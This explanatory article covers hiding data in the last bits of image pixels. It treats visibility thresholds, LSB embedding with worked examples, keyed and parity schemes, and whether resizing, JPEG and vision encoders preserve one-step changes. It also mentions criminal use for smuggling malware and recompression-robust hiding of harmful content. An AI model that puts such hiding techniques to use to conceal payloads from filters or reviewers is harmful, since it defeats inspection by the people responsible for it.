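# Hiding data in image pixels: how one-step changes carry information, and when vision models can read them

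## Pixel values, the limits of the eye and what a vision model receives

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message so that its existence goes unnoticed. Digital images suit it well because an image is a long list of whole numbers, many of which can change slightly without changing what a person sees. The smallest possible change is 1, such as when a red value of 200 becomes 201. Comparing the two files number by number reveals the change at once, but people looking at the two pictures almost never notice it. Neural networks that take images as input also work from the numbers, but whether they detect changes that people miss depends heavily on the network and on what counts as detection.

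### How a file stores colour

A colour image is a grid of pixels, and common formats store each pixel as three integers, one each for red, green and blue. Each integer has 8 binary digits (bits), so it ranges from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the most the screen can produce). Equal values in all three channels make a grey, such as the fairly light grey 200, 200, 200. A change of 1 in any of these values is one *step*.

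In binary, 200 is 11001000 (128 + 64 + 8) and 201 is 11001001. The first digit is worth 128 and the last, called the least significant bit or LSB, is worth 1. The same digit taken from every pixel of one channel forms a *bit plane*, a pure black and white picture the same size as the original. The top bit plane of a photograph is a crude but recognisable version of the scene. The bottom one usually looks like static because camera noise hides most of the scene's detail at that level.

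A one-step change to a pixel value can alter more than its last bit. Flipping the last bit of 200 gives 201, and flipping it again gives 200, so the flip only moves a value within that pair. Going from 199 to 200 is also one step, but it changes four bits, from 11000111 to 11001000.

Whether a one-step change survives storage depends on the file format. A lossless format such as PNG compresses the integers so that every one can be recovered exactly. A lossy format such as JPEG saves more space by storing an approximation that only has to look right, so a difference of 1 can be lost.

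### Why one step usually escapes notice

Eyes respond to light, so the integers have to pass through a screen before anyone can ask what is visible. The relation between number and light is not proportional. Most computer monitors follow a curve called sRGB, which, as Mantiuk (2016), in *Perceptual display calibration*, explains, stays close to a power law with exponent 2.2: half the maximum number produces only about a fifth of the maximum light. The exact formula appears in W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* (W3C is the body that sets standards for the web). For a value *v* above 10 it is

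light = ((*v*/255 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

with a short straight line for the darkest values. The three results then combine into luminance, the physical counterpart of brightness, with unequal weights: 0.2126 for red, 0.7152 for green and 0.0722 for blue.

Put 200 into the formula and it gives 0.5776 of full light; 201 gives 0.5841. That is an increase of 1.1%, and it is what happens to the luminance of a grey pixel when all three channels go up by one step together. If only red goes up, the weight of 0.2126 applies and luminance rises by 0.24%. (For green alone the figure is 0.80%, for blue alone 0.08%.)

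Whether people can see a 0.24% change depends on their *contrast threshold*, the smallest contrast they reliably detect. *A visual model for predicting chromatic banding artifacts* (Denes, Ash and colleagues, 2019) defines contrast as the difference in luminance divided by the luminance of the background. The threshold varies with brightness. *Grayscale Resolution* (2020), a white paper from JVC, which makes medical screens, quotes the DICOM standard for medical imaging, which puts the just-noticeable change at 0.67% for a luminance of 500 candelas per square metre and at 2.4% for 1 candela per square metre. On a monitor with a peak of 200 candelas per square metre, a grey with pixel value 200 has a luminance of about 115, which is between those two levels. The red step of 0.24% is well below both thresholds. The 1.1% step in all three channels lies between them, so it is a borderline case.

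Viewers can also sometimes detect a pattern below the threshold contrast. In the model that Denes and colleagues fitted to their viewers' responses, the chance of detection rises smoothly with contrast, and the threshold is the contrast at which it reaches 50%. A pattern at half that contrast still has about a 16% chance of being detected, or about 6% on the steeper curve that they describe as the usual estimate.

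These thresholds apply to patterns that cover some area. A single altered pixel is harder to see because the eye is less sensitive to very fine detail. Detail is usually measured by *spatial frequency*, the number of light-dark cycles of a pattern per degree of the visual field. A contrast sensitivity function gives the sensitivity (the inverse of the threshold) at each frequency. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) presents one built from the measurements of 18 earlier studies. Human sensitivity peaks between 2 and 4 cycles per degree, according to *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025). A modern monitor at a normal distance shows about 60 pixels per degree, so the peak corresponds to patterns that repeat every 15 to 30 pixels. A pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next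 has 30 cycles per degree, where sensitivity is much lower. In central vision, blur in the eye's optics can account for this drop, according to Ashraf and colleagues. The light from one altered pixel spreads into its neighbours before it reaches the retina.

Small size and surrounding texture also make pixel changes harder to see. The eye's sensitivity to a pattern grows with the pattern's area until it levels off, and one pixel has almost no area. A pattern is also harder to see on top of another pattern of similar scale and orientation. This effect, called masking, is why grass or fabric conceals small changes better than a blank wall does.

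A one-step change in red alone shifts the hue very slightly as well as the luminance, and the 0.24% figure leaves out the hue shift. This probably makes little difference for isolated pixels, since colour vision is worse at fine detail than brightness vision. Ashraf and colleagues cite an estimate of about 12 cycles per degree for the finest red-green pattern people can resolve. Dark areas are a more serious complication because the sRGB curve is steep in relative terms near black. Going from a grey of 20 to a grey of 21 raises the light by 7.2%. The increase is smaller on a real screen, because black pixels still glow a little and the glass reflects the room. With the typical values that Mantiuk uses for an office monitor (a peak of 200 candelas per square metre, a black level of 0.5 and dim room light), the step comes to about 4.9%, still about twice the 2.4% that JVC quotes for a slightly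 darker screen. It is therefore safe to call one step invisible for a lone red value in a light area, but much less safe when all three channels move together in a dark patch.

### When a single step shows

Large smooth areas are the familiar exception, where people can see one-step changes even in images with no hidden data. Suppose a sky brightens from 200 to 210 over 200 pixels. The file has no values between 200 and 201, so the sky brightens in bands 20 pixels wide. People see the edges of these bands as faint contours, an effect known as banding.

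Denes and colleagues explain why banding is visible by subtracting the smooth gradient from the staircase. This leaves a sawtooth wave with one tooth per band. A sawtooth is a sum of simple waves, the strongest of which repeats once per band. In the sky example, that is once every 20 pixels. At 60 pixels per degree, this gives 3 cycles per degree, where human sensitivity peaks. The step is no larger than before, but it now runs along a clean edge hundreds of pixels long. The eye may even amplify it. *BBAND Index* (2020) compares the bands to Mach bands, an illusion in which early stages of vision exaggerate the contrast at an edge. In earlier work reviewed by *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Banding Artifacts on Compressed Videos* (2025), the two essential factors are the area of the bands and the contrast across their edges.

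The clearest evidence comes from video. In *CAMBI*, Tandon, Afonso and colleagues (2021) encoded nine short clips from the Netflix catalogue in various ways at 8 bits and had 23 viewers rate how annoying the banding was, from unwatchable to imperceptible. A false contour of this kind is exactly one step high in 8-bit video, yet the ratings covered the whole scale. They barely correlated with PSNR, a standard quality score computed from the average squared difference between pixel values (the rank correlation was −0.20, where a useful score would be close to +1). All 86 encodings had a PSNR above 40 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about two and a half steps or less. A measure that Tandon and colleagues designed around the contrast sensitivity function matched the ratings closely, with a correlation of −0.92 (negative because a higher score means more banding). The study shows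 that the numerical size of a change is a poor guide to whether people see it. It is weak evidence of how often a casual viewer would object, because its viewers already knew what banding looked like and were told to judge the worst of it.

The usual fix for banding is dithering. Software adds a little noise before rounding, so pixels near a contour round up or down at random and the sharp edge disappears. This helps explain why hidden data can be so hard to see even in a sky, since one-step changes to scattered pixels look much more like dither than like a band.

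### What reaches a vision model

A neural network gets its input from the file without any of this machinery. Software decodes the file into integers and usually resizes the image, which can destroy a one-step difference. It then rescales the integers to decimals, most simply by dividing by 255, so 200 becomes 0.7843 and 201 becomes 0.7882. Many systems also subtract an average and divide by a typical spread, which changes only the units.

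The network that turns these decimals into features, lists of numbers that later stages can use, is the *vision encoder*. Many encoders begin by cutting the image into small squares called patches. For an input of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 16 by 16, that makes 196 patches, each with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 decimals. The first layer, the *patch embedding*, multiplies those 768 decimals by a table of weights, learned during training, and produces a vector for each patch. Each entry of the vector is a weighted sum:

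entry = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈ + constant

If one red value goes up by one step, the corresponding x goes up by 1/255, or 0.0039, and the entry changes by 0.0039 times the weight on that x. With a weight of 0.05, the entry changes by 0.0002. This change is tiny, but it remains unless the weight is zero or the computer rounds it away. If many values in the patch change at once, their contributions add up when their signs match those of the weights, and largely cancel when the changes are random.

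Unlike the human eye, a vision model has no lens to blur neighbouring pixels together, and no screen turns its integers into light. The steps from 20 to 21 and from 200 to 201 therefore both reach the model as a difference of 0.0039, although on a screen the darker step is several times larger as a relative change in light. A model also has no viewing distance. When Cai and colleagues tested 45 image encoders on patterns from human vision research, they had to assume 60 pixels per degree, a choice they call arbitrary, to express the patterns in cycles per degree. They also had to assume a display with a given peak brightness to relate pixel values to light. They altered the models to accept fractional pixel values because the rounding errors of 8-bit images are often larger than the human thresholds they wanted to test.

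A model doesn't necessarily detect every step. No optical limit prevents this, but the model's weights come from training on ordinary images and may not make use of differences this small. Models have their own contrast thresholds, which researchers can measure much as they do for people. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) does this by showing a model a pattern at varying contrasts and asking whether the pattern is there.

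### Information present and information usable

Suppose a message is hidden in the last bits of an image's pixel values, and the image reaches a model with every value intact. The model has the message in the sense that the values determine it completely, but it may have no information about the message that it can use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the most useful account of this difference.

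Their starting point is a flaw in the classical measure. Claude Shannon's information theory asks how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and takes for granted a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By Shannon's measure these carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code. For anyone who cannot break it they are close to worthless. So Xu and colleagues add the reader to the definition. Let V be the set of prediction methods the reader can use. The usable information that X carries about Y is

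I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

where the first term is the average surprise, in bits, of the best method in V when it has to predict Y without seeing X, and the second is the same thing when it does see X. When V contains every possible method, the formula gives back Shannon's measure.

The amount of usable information a pixel value gives about its last bit depends on what the reader can do with the value. Suppose the red value is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 255, and let Y be its last bit, which is 0 for even values and 1 for odd ones. Without seeing the value, a reader can do no better than give even odds, with one bit of surprise. A reader who sees the value and can divide it by 2 and check the remainder is always right, so the usable information for that reader is one full bit. Now suppose the reader can only compare the value with a single cut-off and give odds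 for each side. Because odd and even values alternate, both sides of almost any cut-off contain nearly equal numbers of each. This reader does best by placing the cut-off so that it separates 0, which is even, from all the other values, and this gains only about 0.004 of a bit.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states this more generally: a highly nonlinear encoding can hold a lot of information, of which a given predictor can use only a little. Whether a pixel value is odd or even is about as nonlinear as a function of one number can be, since the answer switches 255 times between 0 and 255. A network built from weighted sums and simple bends can approximate this function in principle, but it needs many bends to do so, and there is no obvious reason ordinary training on photographs would produce them.

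Processing can also create usable information, although it cannot create Shannon information. If the remainder is computed beforehand and the cut-off reader receives that 0 or 1 instead of the value, its score rises from 0.004 to 1. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) makes the same point about decryption. Xu and colleagues consider this a strength of the definition because it fits what neural networks do. The features that a network computes from an image contain no more Shannon information about its label than the pixels did, but they make the label far easier to predict.

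Whether a message counts as usable depends on which readers V includes. The definition takes the *best* method in V, and a trained model is only one method. If V is everything that networks of a certain design could learn, a message may count as usable although no network of that design has yet learned to read it, while the same message may count as unusable if V is one finished model answering questions in words. In a common experiment between these two cases, researchers leave the model unchanged and train a small extra predictor on its features. If the predictor succeeds, the features still carry the information in a form it can use, but the model itself may or may not be able to report it.

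A step can also affect a model without anyone being able to read it. If a feature adds up all 768 decimals in a patch, raising any one of them by a step raises the feature by 0.0039, which could change a later decision that depends on the sum. But the sum is the same whichever value was raised, and without the original image for comparison, no one could tell from the sum that anything had changed.

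## A text message in the last bit of the red channel

The most common way to hide data in pixels is *LSB replacement*, which overwrites the last bit of chosen pixel values with the bits of a message. To read the message, a reader only has to tell odd values from even ones. The original picture is the *cover image*, the altered picture is the *stego image*, and the hidden data are the *payload*.

### Hiding and reading one letter

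Computers store text as numbers. In ASCII, an old character code that most newer ones still build on, a capital A is 65, which is 01000001 in eight bits (64 + 1). Hiding the letter takes eight pixel values, one for each bit. Here are the red values of eight neighbouring pixels before and after:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red value before | 200 | 201 | 199 | 198 | 203 | 202 | 200 | 197 |
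| Its last bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Message bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red value after | 200 | 201 | 198 | 198 | 202 | 202 | 200 | 197 |

Six of the last bits already match the message, so those values stay as they are. The third and fifth values each go down by one step.

To recover the letter, a program reads the new values in order and writes 0 for each even number and 1 for each odd one. This gives 01000001, which is binary for 65, the character code for A. The program doesn't need the cover image. It can't determine which two values changed, but it doesn't have to, because the message is in all eight last bits, including the six that were already correct.

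In general, if *c* is the cover value, *m* the message bit and *s* the stego value, then

embedding: s = c − (c mod 2) + m

extraction: m = s mod 2

where "mod 2" means the remainder after division by 2. The embedding formula rounds *c* down to an even number and then adds the message bit. A value therefore stays within its pair, and the result never leaves the range from 0 to 255.

The same formulas work for the last *k* bits of each value, with 2^k in place of 2 and *m* as any whole number from 0 to 2^k − 1. With two bits per value, the letter A splits into 01, 00, 00 and 01, so it needs only four pixel values.

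### Capacity and distortion

An image of 1024 by 1024 pixels has 1,048,576 values in each of its red, green and blue channels. At one bit per value, the three channels together hold 3,145,728 bits, or 393,216 eight-bit characters. That is roughly 65,000 words of English, the length of a short novel. The red channel alone holds a third of this.

At full capacity, about half of the values change. Each message bit has an even chance of matching the last bit already there, as long as the message bits are unrelated to the image and either the message bits or the old last bits contain equal numbers of zeros and ones. A changed value is off by exactly one step, so its squared error is 1; an unchanged value has a squared error of 0. The mean squared error (MSE) is therefore 0.5. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, the PSNR of the previous section, compares this with the square of the largest possible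 value:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE) = 10 × log₁₀(65,025 / 0.5) ≈ 51.1 decibels

With two hidden bits per value, the old and new last two bits each form a number from 0 to 3. If all 16 combinations are equally likely, four leave the value unchanged, six change it by one step, four by two, and two by three. The squared errors add up to 6 × 1 + 4 × 4 + 2 × 9 = 40, so the MSE is 40/16 = 2.5. For *k* bits, the same calculation gives an MSE of (4^k − 1)/6.

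| Bits per value | Capacity of the 1024 × 1024 image | Values changed | Largest change | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,145,728 bits | 50% | 1 step | 0.5 | 51.1 dB |
| 2 | 6,291,456 bits | 75% | 3 steps | 2.5 | 44.2 dB |
| 3 | 9,437,184 bits | 87.5% | 7 steps | 10.5 | 37.9 dB |

Each extra bit adds the same amount of capacity but multiplies the error by about four. Researchers who work on watermarks (marks of ownership or origin inside a picture) often treat about 39 decibels as the lowest acceptable quality, and using three bits per value gives slightly less than that. The banding study showed that this threshold is only a rough guide.

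Most messages are far smaller than the limit. A 1,000-character text takes 8,000 bits, or 0.25% of the capacity, and changes about 4,000 values. The PSNR over the whole image is about 77 decibels.

### What the reader has to know

The stego image contains the message, but a reader has to know which values to check for parity and how to decode the bits. A wrong guess still produces bits, but they don't decode to the message. In the example, a program that starts one pixel late reads 1000001 followed by an unrelated bit. This makes 130 or 131, and neither is an ASCII character. A program that starts at the right pixel but uses a seven-bit character code reads 0100000 first and prints a space. The reader also needs the right channel and pixel order, since going down the columns gives different bits from going along the rows.

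Every pixel has a last bit, whether or not it holds part of a message, so a program that reads past the end of the message turns camera noise into characters. To prevent this, hiding software usually stores the message's length at the start or a special marker at the end.

The message can be read directly only if the pixel values arrive unchanged. Brightening the picture by one step makes every odd value even and every even value odd, so the A becomes 10111110. A reader who suspects this can flip the bits back. JPEG compression does worse damage because it changes different values by different amounts, and cropping removes some of the pixels and shifts the starting point. In an article on hiding software, published in the Budapest engineering journal *Periodica Polytechnica*, Lenti concludes that data hidden this way cannot serve as a watermark because even small changes to the picture destroy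 the data.

### Encryption and a secret pixel order

The items a reader needs are all easy to guess, and a stranger could try the usual combinations in seconds, so better programs add a secret key. The standard way to think about this is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape, but every letter passes through the warden, Willy, who punishes them if he sees anything encrypted. They have to hide their encrypted message inside something innocent. *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* (Anderson, 1996) adds the usual assumption from cryptography that Willy knows exactly which method they use and lacks only the key.

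A key can do two jobs. The first is to encrypt the message, commonly by expanding the key into a *keystream*, a long series of bits that looks random to anyone without the key. The sender flips each message bit where the keystream has a 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. If the keystream begins 10110010, the letter A (01000001) becomes 11110011. Bob generates the same keystream and applies the same flips to get the A back.

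The encrypted bits look random whatever the message was. If a message bit is 1 with probability *p* and the keystream flips it half the time, the encrypted bit is 1 with probability *p* × ½ + (1 − *p*) × ½ = ½. This removes patterns that would give the message away, such as the 0 in every eighth place of plain eight-bit ASCII text, which anyone who lined up the last bits of an image could easily spot. The encrypted bits may still be too random for the picture, because the last bits of real photographs are not perfectly even, and statistical tests exploit this difference.

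In the better programs that Anderson describes, the keystream also selects which pixel holds each encrypted bit. For example, if the key puts the unencrypted bits of the letter A into the eight red values in the order 6, 3, 8, 1, 5, 2, 7 and 4, the values become 200, 200, 199, 199, 202, 202, 200 and 196. Bob reads them in the key's order and gets 01000001. A stranger who reads from left to right gets 00110000, the ASCII code for the digit 0.

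A secret order set by a key also scatters the changes. In the 1024 by 1024 image, a text of 1,000 characters written row by row in the red channel would fill about the top eight rows. In the secret order, it occupies about one pixel in 131 across the whole picture.

Some parts of an image, such as flat areas of a single colour or sharp edges, are worse than others for hiding a bit. Anderson describes programs that check the eight pixels around each candidate and skip that pixel if their brightness varies very little or very much. Bob has to skip the same pixels, but he sees only the stego image, so the check has to give the same result before and after embedding. It does if it uses only the upper seven bits of each value.

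He also proposes a more flexible scheme in which the key determines a small group of pixels for each message bit, and the bit is the parity of the group's last bits. If the parity is wrong, Alice can change any one pixel in the group, so she picks the one where the change is least visible. Grouping also makes the two parities more equally common than the two values of a single last bit. If 60% of last bits are 1, the parities split 52 to 48 for pairs and 50.4 to 49.6 for triples.

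Anderson also describes a use of parity that needs no shared secret. Bob publishes a *public key*, which lets anyone encrypt a message that only he can decrypt. Alice encrypts her message with it and stores each encrypted bit as the parity of a block of a hundred bits in the cover. The 1024 by 1024 image would carry about 31,000 bits this way in its last-bit planes. Willy can compute all the parities but learns nothing from them, because the parities of innocent pictures look random too. Bob finds his message only by trying to decrypt everything he receives. Changing a single last bit reverses the parity of its block, so the scheme fails if Willy adds noise to the pictures as well as inspecting them.

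### Early work on hidden images and watermarks

Much of the early interest in last bits came from people worried about leaks. *A cautionary note on image downgrading* (Kurak and McHugh, 1992) describes a problem for organisations, such as armies, that classify documents by secrecy. Before such an organisation lowers a picture's classification, say from top secret to public, an insider could hide secret material in the picture, then collect it after the release. An inspector who only looked at the picture would approve it.

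*The image downgrading problem*, on The information hiding homepage, demonstrates this with photographs of an Arctic hare and an F-15 fighter. It overwrites the lowest bit planes of the hare with the highest bit planes of the aircraft. It starts with one bit plane, which hides 64 KB and preserves only a crude black and white version of the aircraft. Each additional bit plane gives the hidden picture more shades and leaves the hare with fewer. With four bit planes, both pictures have 16 levels per channel.

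Other researchers wanted to mark images for legitimate reasons. According to *LSB Algorithm*, a University of Pittsburgh lecture slide, Tirkel and Osborne proposed a last-bit watermark in 1993 that uses a keyed random number generator to pick the pixels. In *A digital watermark* (1994), Van Schyndel, Tirkel and Osborne discussed putting an "undetectable" mark on a standard 8-bit grey image of 512 by 512 pixels. The mark could carry an authentication code or a legend needed to interpret the picture.

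Van Schyndel and colleagues compared two methods. The first changes the last bit plane and is quick to decode. The second adds the watermark to the pixel values as a number. Addition can carry into higher bits, as when 199 becomes 200, so the last bit no longer holds the mark by itself, and a reader has to compare the image statistically with a pattern. They considered the second method harder to decode and therefore more secure, and noted that it would survive some processing, such as averaging.

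In *Techniques for data hiding*, Bender, Gruhl and Morimoto (1995) explain more fully the trade-off between how much data is hidden and how well it survives (a longer journal version followed in 1996). They call replacing the last bit the most common way to hide a lot of data, but recommend such methods only where people closely control what happens to the image. Their own method, Patchwork, also uses one-step changes, but it usually stores only a single bit, which indicates that the picture carries the mark.

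Patchwork uses a key to pick pairs of pixels at random and subtracts the second brightness from the first. In an ordinary picture, the differences roughly cancel when added over many pairs. To mark a picture, the program raises the first pixel of every pair by one step and lowers the second by one, which adds 2 to each difference. With 10,000 pairs, the total goes up by 20,000. Bender and colleagues assume that all brightness levels are equally likely, in which case the total for an unmarked picture would typically differ from zero by about 10,450 (one standard deviation). The mark therefore shifts the total by nearly two standard deviations, and using more pairs makes it easier to detect.

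In a test on three news photographs of about 200 by 300 pixels, a typical picture could carry the Patchwork mark with 98% to 99.9% certainty. After JPEG compression at 75% quality, the certainty was still 85%. Three photographs is a small sample, but the result makes sense because the mark depends on a total over thousands of pixels, so no single pixel has to survive exactly. LSB replacement can hold far more data because it uses each pixel separately, but each of those pixels then has to keep its exact last bit.

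### More data in busy areas

Kawaguchi and Eason (1999), in *Principles and applications of BPCS steganography*, thought existing methods hid too little data, at most about 10% of the cover's size (one bit in eight is exactly 12.5%). Their alternative, *bit-plane complexity segmentation* (BPCS), also uses the higher bit planes, but only where the picture is busy enough to hide the change.

*Principle of BPCS-Steganography*, a page from the method's own website, divides every bit plane into "shape-informative" regions, which have simple, recognisable patterns, and "noise-looking" ones. People rarely notice when a program replaces one noise-looking pattern with another. The planes of a natural image get steadily more complex from the top bit to the last, so the last plane has the most room for hidden data, but grass or gravel can look like noise even several planes above it.

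To find these regions, the program cuts each plane into blocks of 8 by 8 bits and counts the pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours that differ. A block has 56 horizontal and 56 vertical pairs, so the count runs from 0 for a uniform block to 112 for a chessboard. The block's complexity is this count divided by 112, which is near 0.5 for a random block. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, the program overwrites only the blocks with complexity above 0.3, each with 64 bits of payload.

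The receiver measures complexity in the stego image and reads the blocks above the threshold. If a piece of payload is simple, such as a run of 64 zeros, its block would fall below the threshold and the receiver would skip it. The block would also leave a visible flat patch. BPCS solves this by *conjugation*, which flips every second bit of the block in a chessboard pattern. Equal neighbours become different and different neighbours become equal, so a count of *n* becomes 112 − *n*, and a simple block becomes a complex one. The program records which blocks it conjugated so that the receiver can undo the flips. Encrypted payloads hardly ever need conjugation, since a random block averages 56 with a standard deviation of about 5, far above the 34 needed to pass the threshold.

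In ordinary binary, a single step can change several digits (all eight between 127 and 128), so a gentle gradient may look busy in some bit planes even though the pixel values barely change. The project's page therefore recommends *Gray code*, which writes the numbers so that neighbours always differ in exactly one digit.

In an ordinary photograph, BPCS can replace roughly half of the data before the damage becomes apparent. In the 1024 by 1024 image that is about 1.5 MB, four times as much as plain LSB replacement. But changing a bit in the fourth plane from the bottom shifts the value by 8 steps, and changing one in the fifth shifts it by 16. By the formula above, filling half of the bits gives a PSNR of at most about 32 decibels, well below the 37.9 of three-bit replacement. BPCS depends on masking to hide errors this large.

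According to Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, this method fails on files that store each pixel as a position in a colour table, as GIF does, because the next colour in the table may be completely different. Programs can also detect it. *複雑さヒストグラム解析によるBPCSステガノグラフィの埋込み痕跡検出* (永, 新見 and colleagues, 2004), a Japanese paper co-written by Kawaguchi, looks for traces of hidden data in the distribution of block complexities.

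### Uses, lawful and otherwise

Lawful uses mostly keep information attached to a picture. Bender and colleagues suggest hiding captions, which for news photographs are about a kilobyte long, because captions in a file's header often disappear when someone converts the file to another format. They also suggest storing a checksum (a short number computed from the whole image) inside the image to reveal tampering. Last bits can suit this purpose because they are easily disturbed. Most modern colour laser printers similarly hide data on paper, printing a pattern of faint yellow dots that encodes the serial number and the date, which helps police trace counterfeits (Krzyzanowski, 2024, *Steganography & Watermarking*). Criminals use hidden data to smuggle stolen files out of organisations and to get malicious software past filters that treat images as harmless. Krzyzanowski describes a campaign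 by a hacking group called TA558, linked to more than 320 attacks, in which a script downloaded a JPEG image with malicious code inside. That code was probably not in the last bits of the pixel values, because JPEG compression would have scrambled them.

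## The same file given to a vision-language model

A program needs one line of arithmetic per pixel to recover the letter A from eight red values. A *vision-language model*, the kind of model behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes images and text and answers in text. It has no such line built in. When someone uploads a stego image and asks for the hidden message, the pixel values go through resizing, rescaling and a vision encoder before the language part of the model processes the result. A one-step difference may survive these stages, but the model may still be unable to turn it into a letter.

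### One step inside the encoder

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a convenient encoder to follow because its weights and preprocessing are public and many open vision-language models use it or a close relative. It learned by matching images to their captions. For red, CLIP's preprocessing uses an average of 0.4815 and a spread of 0.2686, so the rescaling described earlier turns a red value *v* into

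(*v*/255 − 0.4815) / 0.2686

This maps 0 to −1.79 and 255 to 1.93. One step is 1/255 divided by 0.2686, or about 0.0146, anywhere on the scale. The table traces the values 200 and 201.

| | 200 | 201 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the file | 200 | 201 | 1 |
| Divided by 255 | 0.7843 | 0.7882 | 0.0039 |
| After CLIP's rescaling | 1.1274 | 1.1420 | 0.0146 |
| Rounded to float16 | 1.1270 | 1.1416 | 0.0146 |
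| Rounded to bfloat16 | 1.1250 | 1.1406 | 0.0156 |
| Rounded to an 8-bit format with three fraction bits | 1.125 | 1.125 | 0 |

The last three rows matter because large models rarely compute at full precision. Most use one of two 16-bit formats, float16 or bfloat16. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring numbers are 0.00098 apart in float16 and 0.0078 apart in bfloat16, and the gaps are smaller closer to zero. CLIP's rescaled red values stay between -2 and 2, and one red step is nearly twice the bfloat16 gap, so all 256 red levels stay distinct in both formats. Some systems save memory with 8-bit formats. A common one has gaps of 0.125 between 1 and 2, wide enough to merge eight or nine neighbouring red values.

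The larger CLIP models cut the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so the altered red value is one of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 inputs to the patch embedding. In ViT-L/14, this layer produces a vector of 1,024 entries. Because there are more entries than inputs, the layer need not lose any information, and someone with the weights could in principle recover the 588 values from the exact vector.

With the weight of 0.05 from the earlier example, one red step changes an entry by 0.0146 × 0.05 = 0.00073. If the entry is a little over 1 and the model keeps it in bfloat16, this change is less than a tenth of the gap between neighbouring representable numbers and usually rounds away. About one time in eleven, the entry rounds to the next number instead and moves by the full gap of 0.0078. If all 1,024 entries were like this one, about 95 would move. Some trace of the step therefore survives rounding,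 though it is coarse and erratic.

A hidden message that fills the red channel changes about 98 of the 196 red values in a patch by one step, some up and some down. Most of these changes cancel, so with weights of about 0.05 throughout, the entry shifts by only about 0.007 (√98 × 0.00073). If every change pushed the entry in the same direction, the shift would be about ten times as large. This is why optimised perturbations, covered in a later section, can have a much larger effect with the same number of steps.

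### What resizing and JPEG erase

The image often changes before it gets this far. The simplest way to halve its width and height is to replace each block of 2 by 2 pixels with its average. If all four red values are 200 and one rises to 201, the average rises to 200.25, which rounds to 200, and the step is lost. But if the average was already 200.25, the same step raises it to 200.5, which may round up to 201. Roughly one step in four comes through as a full step in the small image.

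The message is lost either way, because the small image has one value where the message had four bits. Even without rounding, the average could reveal at most how many of the four values were odd, not which ones, and only to a reader who already knew their upper seven bits. CLIP's usual preprocessing shrinks the image much more, to 224 pixels on the shorter side, so each pixel of the result stands for about 21 pixels of the earlier 1024 by 1024 example.

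JPEG keeps the size of the image and loses the step by rounding. It cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. The strength of each pattern, its coefficient, is

F(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ B(x,y) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

where B(x,y) is the pixel value at position x, y in the block, the sum runs over all 64 pixels, and u and v (from 0 to 7) set how fast the wave varies across and down. C is 1/√2 for the index 0 and 1 for all others. If one pixel goes up by one step, the coefficient changes by a quarter of a product of numbers that never exceed 1 in size. No coefficient can therefore move by more than 0.25 (the exact maximum is 0.24).

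JPEG then divides each coefficient by a fixed interval and stores the nearest whole number. At quality 75 out of 100, widely used software uses brightness intervals ranging from 5 for some of the slow waves to 61 for some of the fastest. With an interval of 5, a coefficient of 12.1 becomes 2.42, which is stored as 2. Adding 0.24 to the coefficient gives 2.47, which is also stored as 2. A step in red alone affects brightness even less, because JPEG first separates brightness from colour, and red has a weight of only 0.299 in its brightness formula.

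A full payload doesn't survive much better. Overwriting the last bit of every pixel in a grey image produces a mean squared error of 0.5, which is the same in the coefficients, so a typical coefficient moves by about 0.7. This changes the rounding of perhaps one coefficient in nine when the interval is 5, and about one in a hundred when it is 61. The software that opens the file rebuilds all the pixels from the rounded coefficients, usually with errors of several steps, and the new last bits are almost unrelated to the message.

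This makes ordinary image handling a defence. A service that recompresses or shrinks every upload destroys plain LSB messages without having to detect them. A service that needs full resolution could overwrite all the last bits with random bits, which would reduce image quality as much as filling them with a message.

Hiding methods designed to survive recompression are harder to stop. In *Stego Battlefield*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve ways of using neural networks to hide harmful pictures or text in images, and sent some of the resulting images through social media platforms. Aggressive compression could destroy the payload, but it did less damage when the hiding network had been trained on a simulation of the platform's processing. Recompression therefore reliably stops only messages that need exact pixel values.

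### How current assistants resize images

Two leading providers shrink only large images. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, limits both the longer side of the image and the number of *visual tokens*, the units in which the model's language part receives it. The limits are 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens for Claude 4.7 and later models, and 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens for older ones. Each patch of 28 by 28 pixels takes up one token. According to Anthropic's reference code, images within both limits keep their size. The 1024 by 1024 image takes up 37 × 37 = 1,369 tokens, so it is within the limits for every model. A phone photograph of 4000 by 3000 pixels exceeds the limits for all of them, and the newer models' limits would shrink it to about 2,200 by 1,650.

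Claude also pads the right and bottom edges with empty pixels up to the next multiple of 28, which doesn't change the original pixel values. Anthropic advises developers to resize large images before uploading, so that their copy matches what Claude sees. Developers can also ask for oversized images to be rejected with an error.

OpenAI lets developers choose the level of detail for an image. Its *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6000 by 6000 image sent to GPT-5.6. At the "original" setting, the service refuses the image because it comes to 35,344 patches, over the limit of 30,000. At the "high" setting, the service shrinks it to 2,500 patches. Both counts fit square grids (188 × 188 and 50 × 50) of patches 32 pixels wide, which would make the shrunken image about 1,600 pixels across.

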